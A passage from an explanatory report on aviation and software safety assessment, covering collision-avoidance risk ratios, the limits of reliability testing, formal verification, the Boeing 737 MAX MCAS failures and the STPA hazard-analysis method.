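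Analysts run the encounters with and without the system and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is

P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 10,000 near collisions without TCAS and 1,250 with it. The ratio is 0.125, an eightfold reduction, which is roughly the published estimate when one of the two aircraft has TCAS. When both have it and both crews follow its instructions, the estimated reduction is 62-fold, a ratio of about 0.016. The ratio is a net figure, since some of the 1,250 might be encounters in which the aircraft would have missed each other without TCAS.

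When near collisions are very rare, even millions of simulation runs may produce too few to estimate the risk reliably. Analysts can then simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this. For example, if sudden descents occur in 1 in 1,000 real encounters but in half of the simulated ones, each simulated encounter with a sudden descent counts as 0.002 of an encounter.

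### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and its rules interact in ways that make even small changes hard to assess. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specified what they wanted to avoid and had a computer work out when to alert. They assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. The computer then calculated a table of the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation. For vertical manoeuvres, a situation consists of the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

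The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, starting at the moment of possible collision and working backwards. Suppose, with invented costs, that an alert now has an expected cost of 12. If the system waits one second, the aircraft may drift apart, leaving a cost of 1, or stay on course for a collision, leaving a cost of 40. If the chance of staying on course is 5 per cent, waiting costs

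(0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 40) = 2.95,

so the system waits. If the chance is 40 per cent, waiting costs 16.6, so it alerts. The table stores the result, and the computer moves back another step. In flight, sensors give only an approximate position, so ACAS X averages the costs over the positions the aircraft might be in and picks the cheapest instruction.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS in large sets of simulated encounters. The American standards body RTCA accepted it as the next standard in September 2018. Yet in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that no ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was in operation. The European Union did not recognise the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify there. No rule yet required airlines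 to switch.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both aircraft had TCAS, which told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But a controller had told the passenger jet's crew to descend, and they obeyed him, so both aircraft descended.

The 62-fold estimate excludes this case by assuming that both crews follow their instructions. Suppose that one crew fails to respond in 10 per cent of encounters, and that the protection then falls to the eightfold level. The overall ratio becomes

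(0.9 / 62) + (0.1 / 8) ≈ 0.027,

a 37-fold reduction. Even this is optimistic, because a crew that does the opposite of its instruction is more dangerous than one that does nothing. Katz and colleagues attribute the accident partly to the design of TCAS, which coped poorly when people behaved differently from its assumptions. Today's procedures give TCAS instructions priority over a controller's, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they know that its crew is following one.

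### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac, killing all 67 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's TCAS worked as designed. It announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision, but the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. TCAS gives no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, and the two collided at about 278 feet. Designers had chosen the cutoff because aircraft waiting on the ground set off false alarms. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the cutoff.

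Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each type of equipment, with varying sensor errors. When they let TCAS give instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 65 per cent. With ACAS Xa and the same 300-foot cutoff, it fell by more than 90 per cent. ACAS Xa currently has the same higher cutoff as TCAS and would not have given an instruction in this encounter either. The simulations assumed that the pilots obeyed the instructions. They covered only this encounter, so they do not show how many false alarms a lower cutoff would cause in others. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether a lower cutoff is feasible.

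The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first among the causes of the collision. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, above the river's eastern shore, would pass about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33. That is within the 100-foot limit for a near mid-air collision, so two crews could come dangerously close while following their published paths. Controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the jet in sight, but the NTSB found that he had not positively identified it. The helicopter was also flying above the route's maximum height.

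There had been many warnings:

| Event near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Aeroplane and helicopter on either of two routes within 500 feet of each other | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
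| Close calls with helicopters reported by aeroplane pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

The FAA had access to such data but did not routinely use the position records to track close encounters. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. Aircraft near the airport received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But TCAS gives none to aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the rate does not include conflicts at the height where the collision happened.

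To calculate a collision probability from these counts, analysts would also have needed to know how often pilots misidentify or lose sight of the other aircraft, because many of the pilots could see each other and passed safely. They could have found the 75-foot gap without that data, from the geometry of the two paths. The FAA required annual reviews of its helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done them there.

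### Using these methods for other automated systems

Developers of other automated systems could copy several parts of this approach. Simulated encounters test the whole task, including sensor errors and slow human responses. Traffic records show how often a system faces a dangerous situation and how often it comes close to an accident.

These calculations depend on a trustworthy model of the environment. Aviation has unusually good data for building one, because radar records ordinary flights as well as accidents, and a few numbers describe most encounters between two aircraft. Road traffic is harder to simulate, since pedestrians, cyclists and drivers react to one another in many more ways. Even in aviation, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters while developing ACAS Xa, partly to check their simulations. Katz and colleagues write that modellers have to rely on expert judgement for new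 kinds of aircraft without enough traffic data.

A risk ratio estimated in one environment may not hold in another. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of small aircraft carrying passengers over cities, accounts for ACAS X by applying a risk ratio of 0.005, a 200-fold reduction in risk, instead of simulating the system. If the true ratio over a crowded city were 0.016, as estimated for two airliners with TCAS, the collision risk would be about three times what the study calculated.

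## Can testing show how rarely software fails?

Aviation regulators rely on development assurance for software because no practical amount of testing could show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Testing can support less demanding claims, such as a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Why software fails at unpredictable times

Software has only design faults, which are present throughout its life, but it still fails at unpredictable times. As Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a fault does nothing until an input reaches it, and the outside world determines the inputs. If each input has a probability *p* of causing a failure and the program handles *K* inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

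1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

This is the pump formula with a failure rate of *Kp*.

How often software fails depends on how people use it. Suppose a lift controller fails only when two people press buttons within the same millisecond. It might run for decades in a small block of flats but fail every week in a busy office. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that engineers cannot give software a safety margin as they would a bridge. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 40, but a program that handles the inputs 999 and 1,001 correctly may still fail on 1,000.

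### The number of failure-free tests

If a program fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough tests that a program failing that often would pass them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence, this gives

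n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear operator whose software had to meet this target. The software had to shut down a reactor safely when sensors showed a dangerous condition. The operator owned a simulator that could generate realistic demands. In addition to the evidence that licensing required, it offered the regulator a test in which the software would have to handle 5,000 of these demands without failure. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup that used no software.

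For software that runs continuously, the corresponding condition is e^(−λt) = 1 − C, where λ is the failure rate per hour. To support aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour at 95 per cent confidence, the test would take

t = −ln(0.05) / 0.000000001 ≈ 3 billion hours,

or more than 340,000 years.

If the program fails during the test, programmers fix the fault and the testing starts again. It might seem fair to set the same test as before. But a program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,603 of them by luck, so it would eventually pass if the operator kept trying. Littlewood and Wright instead count the failure as evidence against the program. Their method treats all failure probabilities as equally likely at the start, which makes the first test 4,602 demands long:

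| First failure occurs on demand | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Under this rule, the next test is longer than the first if the failure came early and shorter if it came late. The rule does not account for the chance that the repair introduces a worse fault.

### Tests that do not match real use

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, that earlier demands do not affect later ones, and that testers notice every failure. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a case in which the first assumption failed. A developer assured a team of assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Testing without a jammer would not have revealed the dependence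 on GPS, however many hours the software ran without failure.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that most software also breaks the second assumption because it stores information between runs. A program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs could pass 65,535 tests and fail the next. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. For the same reason, running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

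These examples show how tests can mislead, but they don't show that a failure probability is meaningless for software. Testers could vary the counter and the date along with the other inputs if they knew these mattered. Finding out what matters is difficult, and it gets harder as programs become more complex. Ladkin considers the assumptions realistic for software that returns to a known state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do. He thinks meeting them is close to infeasible for an operating system that runs continuously. Daniels and Tudor also accept that the statistics may be valid for a simple interlock that stores nothing.

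### The gap at one in a billion

Butler and Finelli considered a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

Fixing faults during testing does not save enough time. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08 per cent after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later repair takes more testing and removes less risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only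 once in 5,000 years of running.

The exception is software that acts rarely but is quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing. This exception does not apply to flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing. If the observer began with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program survives another *t* hours is

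t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 per cent. The chance falls to 9 per cent for another 10,000 hours and 0.1 per cent for another million.

Engineers usually know something about their own software, so Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer with a prior opinion. Suppose the observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the program has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failing. In their example, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test. The test raises it by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources.

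The record of the development method is one possible source of evidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes. Daniels and Tudor point to aviation's much longer record, reporting that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to the industry standard failed to meet its requirements. That is strong evidence that the standard works for the kind of software airliners have used. How far this evidence applies to a new program depends on how similar the program is to that software, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

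Other writers have cited an earlier paper by Littlewood and Strigini as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they did not mean this, because the limit depends on the system and the money available for testing. Faster computers now make very long simulated tests affordable. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and detects every wrong answer.

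### Separately written programs

If engineers cannot show that one program is reliable enough, they might have several teams write separate versions of it and use a vote to choose the output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million and the system handles one input a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that two or more versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours if they fail independently. Without independence, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

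In the 1980s Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

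Six of the versions never failed, and the worst gave the wrong answer on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version, and the shared faults were not confined to one university. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

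The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program. Littlewood and Strigini cite other experiments that also found dependent failures. Their general explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail. These hard inputs have the same effect as the contaminated oil in the chemical plant's two pumps.

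Separate versions can still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the same experiment, which found that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. This gain is useful but far smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. The experiment also cannot show what happens at very low failure rates. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

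Cost used to discourage this approach. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap. Anyone who multiplies these failure rates needs evidence that the versions do not share mistakes, especially if the same model wrote them all.

### Safeguards and conservative estimates

Another solution is to design the whole plant so that no program has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower figure must add a separate safeguard. If the software fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and a simple mechanical backup fails on 1 in 10,000, both fail on 1 in 10 million, provided that their failures are independent. Independence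 is more plausible for a program and a mechanical device than for two programs, though a broken sensor that feeds both could still make them fail together.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at some particular rate. A claim that a program has no faults does not weaken the longer the program runs. If there is a 99 per cent chance that it contains no dangerous fault, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it will never fail dangerously.

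The same idea helps when a simple program backs up a complex one. Suppose the complex program fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup failed every time it was needed, both would fail on at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

of demands, or 1 in 100,000. Hard inputs do not undermine this calculation as they undermine the multiplication of two failure rates, because no input can defeat a program without faults. The two estimates must still be independent, and the 1 in 100 needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers still do not agree on what following a safety standard shows about the finished software.

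Experts can often defend only part of an opinion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, laid the basis for conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the part an expert can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a program fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but has no idea how bad it might be otherwise. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

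(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.1.

Testing quickly rules out a program that bad. After 4,603 failure-free demands, the most damaging possibility left is a program that fails about once in 3,000 demands, which could have passed the tests by luck. With that possibility included, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 9,000.

The method helps much less with extreme targets. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure that a flight control program fails less than once per billion hours, and the program then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. The worst case consistent with this evidence is about 4 failures per million hours, roughly 4,000 times the target.

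### Formal proof

Tests cover a sample of inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, someone specifies mathematically what the program must do, and a person or a machine writes a proof that it does. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

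Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

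The seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show that test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 such programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An image library could satisfy them and still display the wrong picture. But ruling out memory errors is still valuable, because attackers often use them to take control of a computer.

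Both the model and the specification have to match reality. Claude's proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so they do not depend on a bug-free compiler. RISC-V is much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, but a week later Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

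The specification is harder to get right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. Their employer sells verification services, but accident records support their claim. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software delayed the thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which help an aircraft slow down, because it was required to deploy them only when both main landing gear legs were carrying weight. The software met this requirement, so a formal proof that it did would have succeeded.

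In a safety case, a proof can replace a large amount of testing for the property it covers, but the specification and the model need separate evidence. It is hard to quantify how much confidence a proof deserves. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

### Frequent updates and attackers

A test result applies only to the software version that was running. Suppose a company operates 10,000 delivery robots day and night and updates their software every week. The fleet runs each version for 1.68 million hours. If no robot fails in that time, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.8 per million hours. The next update resets the count to zero. Daniels and Tudor would let the company carry the earlier hours forward only if it could show that the changes do not affect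 them.

Simulated tests and proofs are easier to repeat than service experience. The reactor operator could run 4,603 new demands on each version. A proof checker can recheck an old proof automatically, though a change to the program may require a new proof.

Attackers also undermine the statistics, because they choose their inputs. A fault that one random input in a trillion would trigger hardly affects a failure rate, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. In Ladkin's example, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, which stops it from doing its safety task. A malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software in that mode almost continuously.

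A proof covers an attacker's inputs as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic presents this as a reason to verify more software now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. Attackers can still exploit anything the proof's model of the system leaves out, for example by jamming a radio signal the software needs.

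## How are hazards found when no component has failed?

Software that meets its specification can still cause an accident if the specification is unsafe. In both fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a sensor gave false readings, and the flight-control software responded as its designers had specified. The pilots did not react as the designers had assumed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). As the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, MCAS activated when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser,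 the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

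Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of aviation's five severity classes. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so Boeing's assessment did not require a second sensor. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator after the 2016 change, and Boeing kept the classification.

That classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure, which includes cutting off the stabiliser's electric motor. Federal guidelines assumed a reaction within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

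The simulator tests also left out many of the effects of a faulty sensor. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, without simulating a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

A Lion Air crew faced this combination on 28 October 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut off the motor and landed safely. The captain did not mention the cutoff switches in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

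Judging by the flight data, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the stabiliser motor on 10 March 2019. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash they appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total for the two MCAS crashes to 346.

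### What the method missed and what Boeing left out

The assessment method had a gap. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, but gave no clear directions for cases in which several alerts sound at once. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with this guidance. It also noted that a joint FAA and industry study had found the available ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory in 2002. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it gave the hazard a mild classification, which reduced both the scrutiny of that assumption and the required protection against single failures.

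Boeing could have used its existing methods to find other problems. A failure modes and effects analysis that followed a false sensor reading through the whole aircraft would have shown MCAS, the stick shaker and the alerts starting together. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer raised a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly. According to Boeing, its experts and pilots discussed this possibility and decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. Boeing had also built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 tanker, which it makes for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column.

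Some information never reached the people who needed it. The House Committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the ten-second reaction, although no rule required it to. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. On the day Boeing approved the more powerful version, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing replies that it told regulators about MCAS by name many times and also told them about the wider range of speeds. An international review found that separate groups within the FAA had received the information in fragments.

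Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance.

Boeing announced a revised MCAS that turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the workings of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA's 2024 guidance still lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly, provided the manufacturers justify the assumption.

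### Accidents as problems of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a critic of safety cases, argues that accidents in complex systems often come from unsafe interactions between parts that work as specified. Making each part more reliable does not prevent such accidents. The MAX's flight computer would have carried out the same commands on both flights even if it had been ten times more reliable.

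Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its information about the state of the process. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* explains that accidents often occur when this model is wrong.

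No component had failed on the Airbus A320 that overran the runway in Warsaw, but its software treated the aircraft as still flying after it had touched down. According to *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017), the pilots could not override the software, and the thrust reversers did not open until nine seconds after touchdown. A fault tree that lists only broken parts would not include the cause of this accident.

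In the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS software and the pilots both controlled the stabiliser, and both had wrong or incomplete process models. The software wrongly detected an approaching stall, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

### STPA step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to find hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the procedure in four steps.

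1. **Define the losses and hazards.** For the MAX, one loss is the death of people on board, and one hazard is that the aircraft descends when the pilots cannot stop it. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: the pilots must always be able to stop a descent.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of every controller, with its commands and feedback. MCAS and the pilots both command the stabiliser. MCAS receives the angle of attack from one sensor, and the pilots receive readings and alerts, none of which names MCAS. The diagram can also include the airline that trains the pilots and the FAA, which approves their manual.
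3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts consider four possibilities: the controller does not give it when safety requires it; gives it when it is unsafe; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. **Write the loss scenarios.** Analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur. The reasons may include broken parts, but also missing feedback, a wrong requirement or a mistaken belief.

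Applied to the command "move the stabiliser to push the nose down", the last two steps might give:

| Kind of unsafe control action | What MCAS does | A possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does nothing as the aircraft approaches a stall | The sensor reads too low |
| Given when unsafe | Pushes the nose down in a normal climb | The sensor reads too high, and nothing compares it with the other one |
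| Wrong time or order | Pushes the nose down again just after the pilots have raised it | The software does not treat the pilots' correction as a sign that the reading is false |
| Continued too long | Moves the stabiliser until the pilots can no longer hold the nose up | The limit applies to each activation and not to the total movement |

The same questions apply to the pilots' decision to cut off the stabiliser motor. They might leave it on because the other alerts suggest an airspeed problem. They might cut it off only when the aircraft is already hard to hold level, or switch it back on while the sensor is still wrong. All of these resemble what happened on the two flights.

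The flaws look obvious in such a table because anyone who writes it today knows how the aircraft crashed. An analyst in 2012 would have filled in many more rows, most of them for accidents that never happened, and someone would have had to decide which rows justified a redesign. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, STPA identifies scenarios and their damage but does not estimate their likelihood, so it cannot show that a design meets a limit such as one failure in a billion hours.

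### Comparisons with established methods

The best-known comparison uses an aircraft's wheel brakes. SAE's safety assessment standard, ARP4761, contained a long worked example of analysing a braking system with fault trees and related methods. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) applied STPA to the same system in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*. An earlier report on this work, quoted in the mailing-list post *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concluded that STPA found hazards the standard's process omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. An example would be pilots unknowingly switching off the automatic brakes and then waiting for them to work.

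The STPA analysts had also developed or taught the method. They compared their analysis with a textbook example rather than an aircraft maker's full assessment, a point Matthew Squair raised in the mailing-list discussion. Ladkin (2014) replied that rerunning a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, though he was wary of generalising too far from the result. He agreed with the study's broader conclusion that engineers have to do better than the traditional methods.

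Established methods can cover interactions too, if engineers apply them fully. Boeing's functional hazard assessment included "uncommanded MCAS". A fault tree can contain an event such as "the software pushes the nose down because one sensor reads high". Chemical engineers have long used HAZOP, which applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part of a process, much as STPA applies its four questions to each command. Engineers can also automate part of the work. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, a project of an Italian research institute and Boeing, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues built mathematical models of a wheel-brake system from another SAE example so that software could analyse its behaviour. When researchers applied both STPA and failure modes and effects analysis to one car's forward collision avoidance system, the two methods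 gave similar results.

Still, a method that requires engineers to ask a question is stronger than one that merely allows it, especially when they are short of time. Some findings may also not fit older formats. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that the helicopter maker Bell planned to add its STPA results to its standard analyses, but found that some unsafe behaviours did not fit into a functional hazard assessment.

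Thomas and Van Houdt collected 60 published evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. The more convincing ones kept the answer from the analysts or made a prediction before an accident:

- In a 2020 study, separate teams of professionals analysed a cooling system with STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis. None of them knew about the incidents that had later occurred in service. Only the STPA team found the design flaws behind those incidents.
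- In 2014 Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had passed its safety reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, as well as a single shared failure that could be catastrophic. Similar systems, approved without STPA, later shut down both engines of an aircraft on two occasions, in ways that the analysis had predicted.
- In a 2017 study of an unmanned aircraft, separate teams used STPA and functional hazard assessment to look for cases in which several controllers coordinate badly. The functional hazard assessment covered none of the cases in five of nine categories, and these five accounted for about 45 per cent of the known hazardous cases.

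The Rolls-Royce result is the strongest because the prediction came before the event, although a list of published successes would not include predictions that never came true. The percentages in the 2017 study measure how much of what STPA found was missed by functional hazard assessment, not how much STPA missed. Thomas, who conducted the 2020 study, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

The FAA, which sponsored the evaluation, also had about 20 of its own specialists try STPA, together with experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies. Most thought it would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. But they already knew the problems, and some had missed part of the discussion. The report recommends that each STPA team include a facilitator with years of experience and warns that success is limited without one. That is probably true of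 any demanding method, but it makes STPA harder to test, because its supporters can blame a poor result on the team.

None of these comparisons counted the hazards that every method missed. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their solution is to take two samples and see how many fish appear in both. Suppose an STPA team finds 40 hazards and a fault tree team finds 30, with 24 on both lists. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

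(40 × 30) / 24 = 50.

The teams have together found 46 hazards, so about four remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to see is probably hard for the other too. Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in separately written programs.

Companies also may not use a better method when one is available. Boeing engineers presented a comparison of STPA with fault trees and other methods in 2014, while the company was developing the MAX. Specialists in the FAA's evaluation said that manufacturers have little reason to show regulators the results of a stronger method, because any new concern could delay certification.

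### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

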